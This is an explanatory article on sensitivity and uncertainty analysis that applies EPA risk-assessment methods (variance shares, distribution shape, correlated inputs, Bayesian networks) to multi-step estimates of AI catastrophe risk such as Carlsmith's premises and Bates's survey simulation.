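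Helton and colleagues call the choice of input distributions the most important part of this kind of analysis, because it determines both the uncertainty and the sensitivities. Since good distributions take a lot of work, they recommend starting with crude ones, finding the inputs that matter, and then concentrating resources on those. This common shortcut works well if the crude distributions are too wide. It has a serious problem if one of them is much too narrow, because its input drops out of the ranking in the first round and may never be reexamined.

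They also advise asking experts for percentiles rather than the mean and standard deviation of a named distribution, because percentiles keep experts closer to the evidence they know. The running example goes against this advice, since it assumes a beta distribution and the same a + b for every premise.

Widening the distributions does not solve every case. Even the widest possible distribution with Carlsmith's 95 per cent as its mean would give the last premise a first-order share of only 4 per cent. Neither a share of variance nor the sensitivity score can show a disagreement about the mean itself, such as the one between the superforecasters and Carlsmith. An assessor should therefore list the fixed and narrow inputs beside the chart and state how much the result would change if each were wrong by a plausible amount.

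### Shares of the logarithm

EPA briefly mentions that assessors can calculate contributions to variance after transforming the inputs, for example by taking logarithms. This suits models that multiply their inputs, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the inputs' logarithms. If the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up, so there are no joint effects and the shares total exactly 100 per cent. The 93 per cent share for intake in the tap water example at the start was calculated this way.

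Inputs can rank differently by their shares of the variance of the logarithm of dose than by their shares of the variance of dose itself. For EPA's water pathway, the fraction absorbed accounts for 56 per cent of the variance of the logarithm and intake for 38 per cent. On the ordinary scale, intake accounts for 45 per cent and the fraction absorbed for 34 per cent. Crystal Ball, which uses ranks, gives the same order as the logarithms because both reduce the weight of a few very large doses.

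In the running example, the premises happen to rank in the same order on the logarithmic scale as on the ordinary one. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for 36 per cent of the variance of the logarithm, feasibility and damage for 11 per cent each, incentives for 5 and the last premise for 1. But the order can depend on the scale. If an assessor gives disempowerment an 80 per cent chance of being 49 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of being 4 per cent, which again averages 40, alignment difficulty contributes more than disempowerment on the ordinary scale (29 per cent against 20) but less on the logarithmic scale (28 per cent against 49).

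The ordinary variance measures spread in percentage points, so the runs with the highest risks dominate it. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 counts as much as a rise from 5 to 50, so very low values can dominate instead. If the assessor lowers the 4 per cent to 0.4 and adjusts the other value to keep the mean at 40, disempowerment's share of the ordinary variance rises only from 20 to 22 per cent, but its share of the variance of the logarithm rises from 49 to 78. The logarithm cannot be calculated at all if any draw is exactly zero.

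With logarithms, the shares also depend again on whether the output is worded as the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. When the chance of catastrophe is small, the logarithm of the chance of avoiding it is almost equal to minus the chance of catastrophe, so its shares are close to those calculated without logarithms. An assessor who takes the logarithm of the risk can therefore name a different leading premise from one who takes the logarithm of the chance of avoiding it. Shares of the logarithm of the risk suit a dispute about orders of magnitude, but they are a poor guide for decisions that depend on the average risk, since the lowest values barely affect that average.

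### An intelligence explosion as a yes-or-no result

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies Sobol shares to a question closer to Carlsmith's. The paper asks whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration of progress, even with no growth in computing hardware or in the number of human researchers. In the model this happens only if two ratios both exceed 1:

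efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research staff

capability returns = (tail index × software share × growth in time horizon) / ((1 − substitution) × growth in research staff)

The table gives the six inputs and the first-order share of the variance for each. Efficiency is AI's research output per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. Growth rates are in log points per year, so 0.69 means doubling every year.

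| Input | Central value | Range | First-order share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Tail index (how much research work lies in long tasks) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution (how easily one research task can replace another) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of growth in time horizon | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
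| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

With the central values, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45. In 200,000 draws, the efficiency condition held in 56 per cent, the capability condition in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. If the two conditions were independent, both would hold in 48 per cent of draws. The actual share is slightly higher because slow growth in staff raises both ratios at once. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is the proportion of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

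Each draw either produces an explosion or does not, so the result is 1 or 0 and its variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. Shares of this variance can still be interpreted in the usual way. Learning the growth in efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the variance on average, which means that the estimated 49 per cent probability of an explosion would typically move up or down by about 34 points. In the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, none produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth.

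Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent of the variance. That leaves 31 per cent for joint effects between efficiency and those inputs, so efficiency's total share is 76 per cent. The inputs that appear only in the capability ratio have tiny shares because that ratio is usually well above 1, and efficiency was lower than the ratio in 80 per cent of draws.

Tadepalli concludes that better measurement of efficiency is the most valuable step towards knowing whether an explosion is plausible. This is a reasonable use of the method, because researchers can measure growth in efficiency. But efficiency's 45 per cent share of the variance depends on its distribution, which pools published estimates of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The width of the pooled distribution is an average of the widths of the individual estimates and does not reflect the distance between them. The lowest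 estimate lies almost six standard deviations below the centre on a logarithmic scale, so practically no draw comes near it. A distribution that reflected the disagreement would probably give efficiency an even larger share.

A factor that a model leaves out contributes zero to the variance, just as a fixed input does. Tadepalli describes the computing power that researchers need for experiments as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, but the model does not include it, so it accounts for none of the variance in the model's results.

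Carlsmith's catastrophe is also a yes-or-no event, and treating it as one removes the need for a distribution over each probability. Each premise is then randomly true or false, and is true with the probability Carlsmith gave it. The squared CV of a premise with probability m is (1 − m) / m, and P, which is 1 divided by the product of the six probabilities, is 19.5. The first-order shares are 8 per cent each for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, 3 per cent each for feasibility and damage, and about 1 per cent or less for each of the other two.

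The remaining 76 per cent of the variance comes from interactions among the premises, because a catastrophe needs all six to be true. Finding out that alignment is difficult would raise the estimate only from 5.1 to 12.8 per cent, while finding out that it is not would lower the estimate to zero. Nobody has to invent a spread to calculate these shares, but the ranking of the premises again depends only on how unlikely Carlsmith thought each one was.

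## Changing the shape of the input distributions

Every share of variance depends on the distributions chosen for the inputs. EPA asks assessors to check how much the choice matters by rerunning the model with another distribution that is about as plausible. In EPA's example, a lognormal and a gamma distribution, which both start at zero and have a long upper tail, describe an input equally well. The assessor runs a simulation with each and compares the two sets of risk estimates from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile, the range that Superfund managers use for a reasonable maximum exposure.

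### The test on tap water

Suppose people drink an average of 1 litre of tap water a day, with a standard deviation of 0.58 litres, the same relative spread as in EPA's hazard index. The table compares a lognormal and a gamma distribution with this mean and standard deviation. If nothing else varies, the dose is proportional to the intake.

| Percentile | Lognormal (litres a day) | Gamma (litres a day) |
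|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 90th | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| 95th | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| 99th | 3.02 | 2.80 |
| 99.9th | 4.54 | 3.74 |

This choice matters to an assessor who reports the 99.9th percentile, where the lognormal intake is 21 per cent higher, but not to one who reports the 95th. EPA points out that analysts typically have the least information about the tails of their inputs. Some alternatives can be ruled out before running the simulation. For example, a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would have one person in 24 drinking a negative amount.

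In another EPA illustration, choosing a beta distribution instead of a lognormal one for an ingestion rate changes the 95th percentile of risk by a factor of 10, which EPA treats as a sign that the assessor may need to look further. A change of shape alone could not do this to an input like water intake with a mean of 1 litre and a standard deviation of 0.58, because its 95th percentile must lie between about 0.9 and 3.5 litres whatever the shape. A tenfold change therefore points to a far more variable input, or to two distributions that differ in mean or spread as well as shape. The assessor should find out which before collecting more data.

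EPA advises starting with what is known about a quantity when choosing alternative distributions for it. Multiplying many random quantities together tends to produce a lognormal distribution, and adding them tends to produce a normal one. Limits on a quantity also rule out some distributions. For example, EPA rejects a lognormal distribution for the fraction of a chemical that the body absorbs, because that fraction cannot exceed 1. The agency later suggested a beta distribution, while acknowledging that it generally has no physical mechanism behind it. The probabilities of the premises in a multi-step estimate cannot exceed 1 either. A lognormal distribution with the mean and spread of the last premise in the running example would put 29 per cent of its draws above 1.

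When data are scarce, EPA wants assessors to consider the widest family of distributions consistent with what is known. Tests of statistical fit are little help because, with a small sample, they fail to reject many candidates. For preliminary work, EPA suggests a uniform distribution if the assessor knows only the lowest and highest possible values, and a triangular one if the most likely value is also known. It strongly recommends running a separate simulation for each candidate. It advises against giving the candidates made-up probabilities and mixing them in one run, which would produce a single 95th percentile and hide the differences between the candidates' results.

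### Sampling published estimates

When no measurements exist, an analyst can build the input distributions from other people's estimates. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) does this for the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. The Fermi paradox is that reasonable-looking values imply many civilisations, yet we have found none.

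Sandberg and his co-authors blame the habit of using a single number for each factor. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If the analyst uses the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If the analyst instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of runs.

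They then turned to the published estimates, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations. They collected the values that authors had used for each factor, picked one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. These synthetic estimates had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30 per cent of them were below 1. Someone who takes this literature seriously should therefore put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at about one in three, and should not be very surprised that we have seen no sign of other civilisations.

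### Bates's simulation

Bates applied the same method to AI in a 2022 essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund put the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, once AGI exists, at 15 per cent. It had given 3 per cent as an example of a figure that would make it change direction.

Carlsmith's numbers did not quite fit the contest's question, so Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey asked about six premises adapted from Carlsmith's. It took the invention of AGI as given, so it dropped the feasibility premise. It also added a premise to exclude catastrophes that people cause deliberately. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked one respondent's answer for each premise at random and multiplied the six answers.

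Bates summarised the runs with a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.25. To average n probabilities this way, one multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. The method fails if any answer is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so Bates changed those answers to 1 and 99 per cent.

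The result was 1.6 per cent. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3 per cent, and Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world. But about 5 per cent of the runs gave a risk of 50 per cent or more, which pulled the simple mean far above the geometric mean. The essay's conclusion puts the simple mean at perhaps 15 per cent, but the simulation gave 9.65 per cent.

Bates explains that low and high draws do not cancel out. Four premises at 60 per cent and one at 10 per cent multiply to about 1 per cent, and even a sixth premise at 100 per cent cannot raise that. With six premises and 42 widely varying opinions, most runs contain at least one low answer.

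Bates ran two sensitivity analyses. One used only the answers of the 14 self-described experts. The other replaced the survey with the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, set the probability that AGI is invented to 100 per cent, and multiplied the remaining odds by 1.5 so that the total matched the Future Fund's 15 per cent. Bates calls that adjustment completely ad hoc. In both analyses, the share of runs with a risk below 3 per cent fell from about half to between 35 and 40 per cent, and the geometric mean rose, most in the expert-only analysis. Both still produced many low-risk runs and a few very dangerous ones.

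Bates also found the same pattern using Carlsmith's and his reviewers' numbers without the adjustment, and broadly the same pattern using a shortened version of Carlsmith's model. When Bates varied each of Carlsmith's own estimates by at most 1 per cent, the runs clustered around Carlsmith's original answer, as expected when the inputs are nearly certain.

These reruns changed the simulation's input answers but kept the geometric mean, which is very sensitive to a few extreme opinions. Discarding the highest and lowest 10 per cent of the answers to each premise, as a reader suggested, raised the result from 1.6 to about 7 per cent, well above the Future Fund's threshold.

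### Why the mean does not move

The MTAIR team, who built the interactive version of Carlsmith's model, reproduced the effect and then argued that it has no bearing on how safe we are. They gave each of Carlsmith's six estimates a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve, and then widened all six step by step. The median result fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, and even the 75th percentile eventually fell, but the mean barely changed.

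They saw a paradox in this. If the median were the right number, we would be safer the less we knew about AI, and research that made us more certain could make a catastrophe more likely.

The proof that the mean stays put takes two lines. Write E for the mean and cov for the covariance, which is zero when two quantities are independent:

1. E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + cov(X, Y), by the definition of covariance, so E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] if X and Y are independent.
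2. Multiplying in the other premises one at a time gives E[X₁X₂…X₆] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[X₆], which contains the mean of each input and nothing about its shape.

A small example shows how the median can fall at the same time. Suppose the probabilities of two premises are each equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent, with a mean of 40. The four possible products are 4, 12, 12 and 36 per cent. Their mean is 16 per cent, the same as 40 per cent of 40 per cent, but their median is 12. High draws make up for low ones in the mean, but they do so in a small number of runs where every draw is high.

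The effect also reverses if the model assumes that catastrophe is certain unless people prevent it. Suppose they must solve two problems to do so, and the chance of solving each is equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent. The median chance of survival is 12 per cent and the mean is 16, so a reader who relied on the median would think that uncertainty made catastrophe more likely. The MTAIR team pointed out this reversal for a chain of six technical problems.

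Bates's survey results match the proof. The simple means of the answers to the six premises multiply to 9.74 per cent, and the simulation's simple mean was 9.65 per cent. Sampling noise and a few missing answers could account for the gap. Bates describes the simulation as turning a naive estimate of 18.7 per cent into 1.6 per cent. The 18.7 comes from taking the geometric mean of odds for each premise and then multiplying, and the 1.6 comes from multiplying first and then taking the geometric mean. The order would make no difference with simple means.

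If each run is a world we might live in, as Bates treats it, the probability of catastrophe also cannot be 1.6 per cent. The 5 per cent of worlds with a risk of at least 50 per cent alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to that probability.

### Empty galaxies and catastrophes

Sandberg and his co-authors avoided this mistake because they were asking about the chance that the number of civilisations is zero, not about the average number. In their toy example, the average is 100 whether the analyst uses midpoints or random draws, as the proof requires. Random draws change the chance of zero because spreading out the factors moves more of the distribution near zero.

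The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Bates quotes, explained the point with a coin flip. If God made 10 billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average would be 5 billion, but there would be a 50 per cent chance of no civilisations at all, so the average would be useless for explaining why we see none.

Now suppose the coin sets the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent on heads and zero on tails. Each outcome is itself a probability, and nobody knows which one applies to our world, so the figure to use for a bet or an insurance premium is the mean, 5 per cent, as with any second-order distribution.

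EPA's test compares percentiles because its simulations mostly describe people. When the 95th-percentile dose rises, someone in the town swallows more of the chemical. The 95th percentile of a multi-step estimate of AI catastrophe is how high the estimate could be under some combination of opinions, not the risk to any person. A decision that depends on whether the catastrophe happens therefore has no counterpart to the percentile that matters to EPA.

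Percentiles do matter if someone can find out more before deciding. When readers objected that the runs ought to be averaged, Bates gave the example of a house with a 10 per cent chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells the owner that the chance is 50 per cent for houses wired by a certain Smith and 1 per cent for all others. The owner should now find out who did the wiring, because they would sell the house if it was Smith and do nothing if it wasn't. Until then, what the owner should pay for insurance still depends on the 10 per cent.

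### When geometric means are appropriate

The geometric mean is more defensible as a way of pooling forecasts from several people. A simple average treats forecasts of 99 and 99.99 per cent as nearly the same, although the chance of being wrong is a hundred times smaller in the second. The geometric mean of odds takes proper account of that difference. Its defenders cite two large comparisons in which it beat both the simple average of probabilities and the median. They also argue that, of these methods, only the geometric mean of odds makes a group's forecast respond to new evidence as a single consistent person's would.

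Using odds instead of probabilities matters here. If two estimates of an event's probability are 99 and 1 per cent, their geometric mean is about 10 per cent. The same calculation for the event not happening also gives about 10 per cent, but the two results should add up to 100. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50 per cent for each.

The same defenders make an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, for which they recommend the simple average. Bates's 5,000 runs fall under this exception because at most one of them can describe the actual world.

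Using the geometric mean of the odds to combine probabilities can lead to bad decisions. Suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 98 per cent of the time or one that lands heads 2 per cent of the time. Your chance of winning is therefore either 49 or 1 per cent, which averages 25 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9 per cent. If you gain $80 for winning and lose $20 for losing, the bet breaks even at a 20 per cent chance of winning. It is worth $5 to you on average, but someone who used the geometric mean would turn it down.

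Anyone who pools the respondents' forecasts geometrically still has to decide which forecasts to pool. Bates also asked respondents directly for the probability of catastrophe, and those answers pool to 23.2 per cent (39.1 for the experts). Multiplying each person's own six answers and then pooling the products gives about 2.3 per cent, a tenth as much. The argument for geometric means does not settle which of these is the group's view. The 1.6 per cent comes instead from 5,000 sets of answers that the computer assembled and that hardly any respondent would recognise.

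### Shapes that leave the estimate alone

The same is true of the running example, which uses Carlsmith's numbers. In the next table, the fifth premise, disempowerment, has seven different distributions, each with a mean of 40 per cent, while the other five premises keep their beta distributions. Three of the alternatives appeared earlier, when changing the spread for this premise changed the ranking of premises by contribution to variance.

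| Distribution for disempowerment | Mean of result | Standard deviation of result | Geometric mean of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 40% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Beta, as in the running example | 5.1% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Uniform from 0 to 80% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| 49% with probability 0.8, otherwise 4% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| 49.9% with probability 0.8, otherwise 0.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
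| 5% or 75%, equally likely | 5.1% | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| 100% with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 0 |

(The geometric means here use probabilities, which makes almost no difference for risks this small.)

Every row has the same mean, but the geometric mean depends heavily on how low the lowest values go. Lowering one unlikely value from 4 to 0.4 per cent cuts the geometric mean from 2.5 to 1.6 per cent, although hardly anyone would act differently on learning that an unlikely event was even less likely. This sensitivity to low values is why discarding the extreme answers changed Bates's result so much.

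The last row shows the widest distribution a premise can have if its mean is 40 per cent, so a modeller who took literally EPA's advice to choose the widest family would use it. Treating all six premises this way gives the yes-or-no version of Carlsmith's estimate described earlier, in which the median is zero and the mean is still 5.1 per cent.

A product of independent premises, then, will always pass EPA's test if the alternative distributions keep each input's mean, because the mean of the product is the product of the means. If an estimate stays the same under five such distributions, that follows from the multiplication alone. The test can still help rank the inputs, because the standard deviation of the result and each premise's share of it change with the shape.

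### Shapes that change it

A new distribution changes the estimate if it moves the mean of an input, which is easy to do by accident. Carlsmith gave one number for each premise, so an analyst who builds a distribution around that number has to decide whether it is the mean, the median or the most likely value.

| How the analyst uses Carlsmith's six numbers | Mean of result |
|---|---|
| As the means of any distributions | 5.1% |
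| As the medians of logit-normal distributions | 4.8% |
| As the most likely values of triangular distributions from 0 to 100% | 2.6% |
| Not at all, with uniform distributions from 0 to 100% | 1.6% |

For the second row, the logarithm of each premise's odds has a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the draws for alignment difficulty fall between 20 and 64 per cent. The mean for alignment difficulty rises slightly, from 40 to 41.7 per cent, because there is more room above 40 than below it. The mean for the last premise falls to 92.7 per cent because there are only 5 points of room above its median of 95. Most of Carlsmith's numbers are above 50 per cent, so the falls outweigh the rises. The MTAIR team also held the medians fixed, so their mean fell slightly as they widened the distributions. They note that it does not change if one holds the means fixed instead.

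The triangular distributions have a much larger effect. They halve the estimate, although the analyst has used Carlsmith's own numbers and followed EPA's suggestion for an input with a known range and a most likely value. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its lowest, most likely and highest values, so the last premise's mean becomes (0 + 95 + 100) / 3, or 65 per cent. With the uniform distributions, which EPA suggests when only the range is known, the analyst discards Carlsmith's judgement and gives every premise a mean of 50 per cent.

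The first of these readings is the right one for a single person's probabilities. The rule about expected future probabilities implies that someone who says 95 per cent has already averaged over their doubts, so a curve with a mean of 65 per cent replaces their answer with a different one instead of describing their doubt about it.

A number that summarises a group's forecasts depends on how they are combined. Suppose five forecasters put a premise at 2, 4, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is about 18, so using the mean instead of the median more than triples any product that includes this premise. Published figures such as the superforecasters' forecasts for Carlsmith's premises are medians, so an assessor who wants to put distributions around them needs the individual answers, or at least some idea of how far the highest are from the rest.

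Dependence between the inputs is the other way the mean can change. If people who are pessimistic about alignment also tend to be pessimistic about disempowerment, the covariance in the first line of the proof is positive, and the mean of the product is higher than the product of the means.

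## Changing the assumed dependence between inputs

If people who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the others, a simulation that draws each premise separately will get the result wrong. Exposure models have the same problem. In EPA's example of the surf scoter, a diving duck, a simulation that draws weight and food intake independently will have some of the largest birds eating the least and some of the smallest eating the most, which real scoters don't do.

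Ignoring a correlation between inputs can make extreme results too rare or too common, depending on the equation. EPA warns that it may understate the extremes of the risk distribution, which happens when a model multiplies two inputs that rise together. Independent draws overstate the extremes when the model instead divides one of those inputs by the other, as a dose equation divides intake by body weight. That is why a correlation between intake and weight lowered the 95th-percentile dose in the tap water example.

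### Testing a range of dependences

EPA prefers assessors to build the dependence between inputs into the model's equation. If heavier people drink more, for example, the assessor can express intake in litres per kilogram of body weight, and weight then cancels out of the dose equation.

When nobody knows the relationship well enough for that, the assessor can impose a rank correlation instead. The computer draws a column of values for each input, then reorders one column until the ranks of the two columns have the chosen correlation. Only the pairing changes, so each input keeps its distribution. But a single correlation cannot describe every kind of link, such as one that exists only among the highest values.

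EPA gives an example of people who eat contaminated fish, where meal size and the number of meals a year both vary. A survey of 250 anglers on the Savannah River in South Carolina suggested that people who eat fish more often also eat larger portions, but left the strength of the link uncertain. EPA therefore ran the model with three rank correlations.

| Rank correlation | Mean intake (micrograms a day) | Median | 95th percentile | 97.5th percentile |
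|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 9.0 |

The median stays the same while the mean and the upper percentiles rise. The advisory level for this chemical is 7.0 micrograms a day, and the 97.5th percentile could be below, exactly at or well above that level, depending on a correlation that nobody has measured well. The anglers' data correspond to a rank correlation of about 0.25, which would put the 97.5th percentile a little over 6 micrograms a day.

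The printed intakes are about four times what EPA's listed inputs produce. A concentration in fish of 100 micrograms per kilogram, instead of the listed 25, would account for the difference. The correlation has the same proportional effect at either concentration, but at the listed one every intake in the table would be far below the advisory level.

Assessors don't need to test every pair of inputs. The effect of a link on the output depends on how strong the link is and how much the linked inputs contribute to the variance, so EPA focuses on the most sensitive inputs, especially when the decision rests on the high end of the distribution. Assessors should also ask why two inputs might be linked. EPA notes that a correlation can arise by chance or from a third factor missing from the analysis, and that such a factor can also hide a real link.

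EPA suggests consulting a statistician before correlating more than two inputs, because the correlations have to be compatible with each other. If A and C each have a correlation of 0.9 with B, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62, so leaving it at zero makes the set of correlations impossible.

### Why tests of single inputs mislead

Dependence between inputs also undermines the earlier techniques. EPA gives the example of varying skin area while body weight stays fixed. Suppose a chemical enters through the skin, so that the dose is proportional to skin area divided by weight. Raising skin area by 20 per cent with weight fixed then raises the dose by 20 per cent. But people with more skin are usually heavier. For bodies of the same shape, 20 per cent more skin goes with 31 per cent more weight, so the dose falls by 9 per cent and the single-input test gets the direction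 of the change wrong. EPA recommends varying linked inputs together.

Correlations between each input and the result have a different weakness, which is that they can count shared influence twice when the inputs are dependent. EPA says they generally give reasonable results when the simulation draws its inputs independently. In the running example, the squared Pearson correlation with the result is 25 per cent for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If the two premises always rise and fall together, each figure becomes 57 per cent, and the pair appears to explain 114 per cent of the variance. A chart that rescales the shares to 100 per cent would hide the double counting.

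Shapley effects, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging the additional variance an input explains across every order in which someone could learn the inputs. Two premises that always move together then each get half of their joint share.

### Linked events and linked estimates

One kind of dependence in a multi-step estimate is between the events themselves. For example, if AI systems are difficult to align, they are more likely to disempower people. Carlsmith's probabilities already allow for this, because his figure for disempowerment assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

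Errors in different estimates can also be correlated, so someone who is too pessimistic about alignment may also be too pessimistic about disempowerment. Multiplying conditional probabilities does not account for this correlation, so a simulation has to include it explicitly.

The earlier proof that independent draws keep the mean unchanged began with this equation for two premises, x and y:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

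The covariance is the Pearson correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment both have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.219. With a correlation of 0.5,

E[xy] = 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.219 × 0.219 = 0.160 + 0.024 = 0.184

The other four premises multiply to 0.321, so the estimate of catastrophe rises from 5.1 to 5.9 per cent. A correlation of 1 doubles the covariance and raises the estimate to 6.7 per cent.

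Adding dependence among the other premises raises the result further. Each pair adds a proportion of the original estimate equal to its correlation multiplied by the two premises' coefficients of variation. For alignment difficulty and disempowerment, this is 0.5 × 0.548 × 0.548, or 15 per cent. Six premises form 15 pairs, which together add 86 per cent if each pair has a correlation of 0.5.

| Assumed dependence | Mean of result |
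|---|---|
| Correlation of −0.5 between alignment difficulty and disempowerment | 4.4% |
| None | 5.1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between alignment difficulty and disempowerment | 5.9% |
| Correlation of 1 between alignment difficulty and disempowerment | 6.7% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair (ignoring smaller effects of three or more premises together) | 9.6% |
| All six premises rise and fall in lockstep | about 14% |

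In the last row, a run that draws the 90th percentile for one premise draws the 90th percentile for all of them. This gives the highest mean that any pattern of dependence can produce from these six distributions. About 40 per cent of runs exceed a 10 per cent risk, compared with about 15 per cent when the draws are independent, because low draws no longer offset high ones. Very low results also become more common, with more than a quarter of runs below 1 per cent instead of fewer than a fifth.

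The inputs may also be negatively correlated. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave a higher figure than his for alignment difficulty and a much lower one for disempowerment. Some people may also start with an overall probability and adjust the steps to fit it, so that a high number for one step requires a low number for another. A fair test should therefore include at least one negative correlation.

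### When the covariance is already in the numbers

It would be a mistake to raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1 to 5.9 per cent. Suppose his doubts about alignment and disempowerment have a common source, such as uncertainty about how well advanced systems will be able to outwit people. Learning that alignment is hard would then suggest that these systems are difficult to handle in general, and should raise his probability of disempowerment. With a correlation of 0.5, that probability should rise from 40 per cent to 0.184 / 0.40, or 46 per cent.

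The disempowerment premise already assumes that alignment is hard. If Carlsmith's 40 per cent is what he believes after taking that fully into account, the simple product is right, and adding a covariance counts the same link twice. If it is the figure he would have given without assuming the earlier premises, he should have said 46 per cent, and the estimate should be 5.9 per cent.

Carlsmith warned that people may fail to imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. For a single person's estimate, the dependence test measures how much this failure could matter. In the running example, correcting for it could raise the answer by 15 per cent if the failure affects one pair of premises, and nearly double the answer if it affects them all.

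This double counting does not arise for a group of experts. Even if each expert conditions perfectly, some will be more worried than others at every step, so multiplying each expert's probabilities and then averaging the results will give a higher figure than averaging the probabilities at each step and then multiplying.

### Drawing premises from different people

Suppose a pessimist gives each of two premises a probability of 80 per cent and an optimist gives each 20 per cent. Multiplying each person's own two answers gives 64 and 4 per cent, which average 34. If a simulation instead picks a person at random for each premise separately, the possible products are 64, 16, 16 and 4 per cent, which average 25. The difference of 9 percentage points is the covariance between the answers to the two premises.

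Bates's simulation drew its six premises this way, which broke up each respondent's answers. This cannot explain why the headline figure of 1.6 per cent was so low, because that figure is a geometric mean. The geometric mean of a product is the product of the geometric means, however the answers are paired. The simple mean does depend on the pairing, so if respondents who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the others higher probabilities, the simulation's simple mean of 9.65 per cent is lower than the average of the respondents' own products.

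When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall risk, their pooled answer was 23.2 per cent, higher than the 18.7 per cent obtained by multiplying their pooled answers to the six premises. The gap may reflect positive dependence between the premises, but respondents may instead have had other routes to catastrophe in mind or judged the question as a whole.

Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and gives the example of whole-brain emulation, or copying a human brain into a computer. If emulation is the best route to AGI, AGI may be more likely to arrive and alignment may also be easier, because the system would start with human values. The simulation would then have to weight its alignment draws by its draws for the arrival of AGI. After some early experiments, Bates concluded that the problem isn't fatal but that a better statistician would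 have to solve it.

Here is an example of a shared cause like this, with invented numbers. Suppose emulation has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving and alignment a 10 per cent chance of being hard. If it doesn't, the chances are 60 and 50 per cent. Overall, AGI has a 66 per cent chance of arriving and alignment a 42 per cent chance of being hard, and multiplying these gives 27.7 per cent. The correct chance that AGI arrives and alignment is hard is 25.8 per cent, found by multiplying the chances within each case and weighting the results by how likely each case is.

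The arrival of AGI makes it a little more likely that emulation succeeded, so someone asked how likely alignment is to be hard *given that AGI arrives* should say 39 per cent, not 42. Anyone who makes that adjustment can safely multiply the probabilities.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents shared causes directly, in a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its causes. In the emulation example, arrows would run from emulation to both the arrival of AGI and the difficulty of alignment. An assessor can then test a range of dependences by changing how much the probabilities in those two tables vary with emulation, instead of choosing a correlation.

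In the usual teaching example, it rains on 20 per cent of days, and a lawn sprinkler runs on 1 per cent of rainy days and 40 per cent of dry ones. Rain therefore affects the grass both directly and through the sprinkler. The grass is wet on 99 per cent of days with both, 90 per cent with only the sprinkler, 80 per cent with only rain and 1 per cent with neither. Adding up the four cases gives a 45 per cent chance of wet grass. Treating rain and the sprinkler as independent would give 41 per cent, because it would overestimate how often both occur.

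*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments about AI risk into networks like this. It automatically builds the kind of model that *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) built by hand from a literature review and engagement with experts. The language model first identifies which claims influence which others, then assigns the probabilities.

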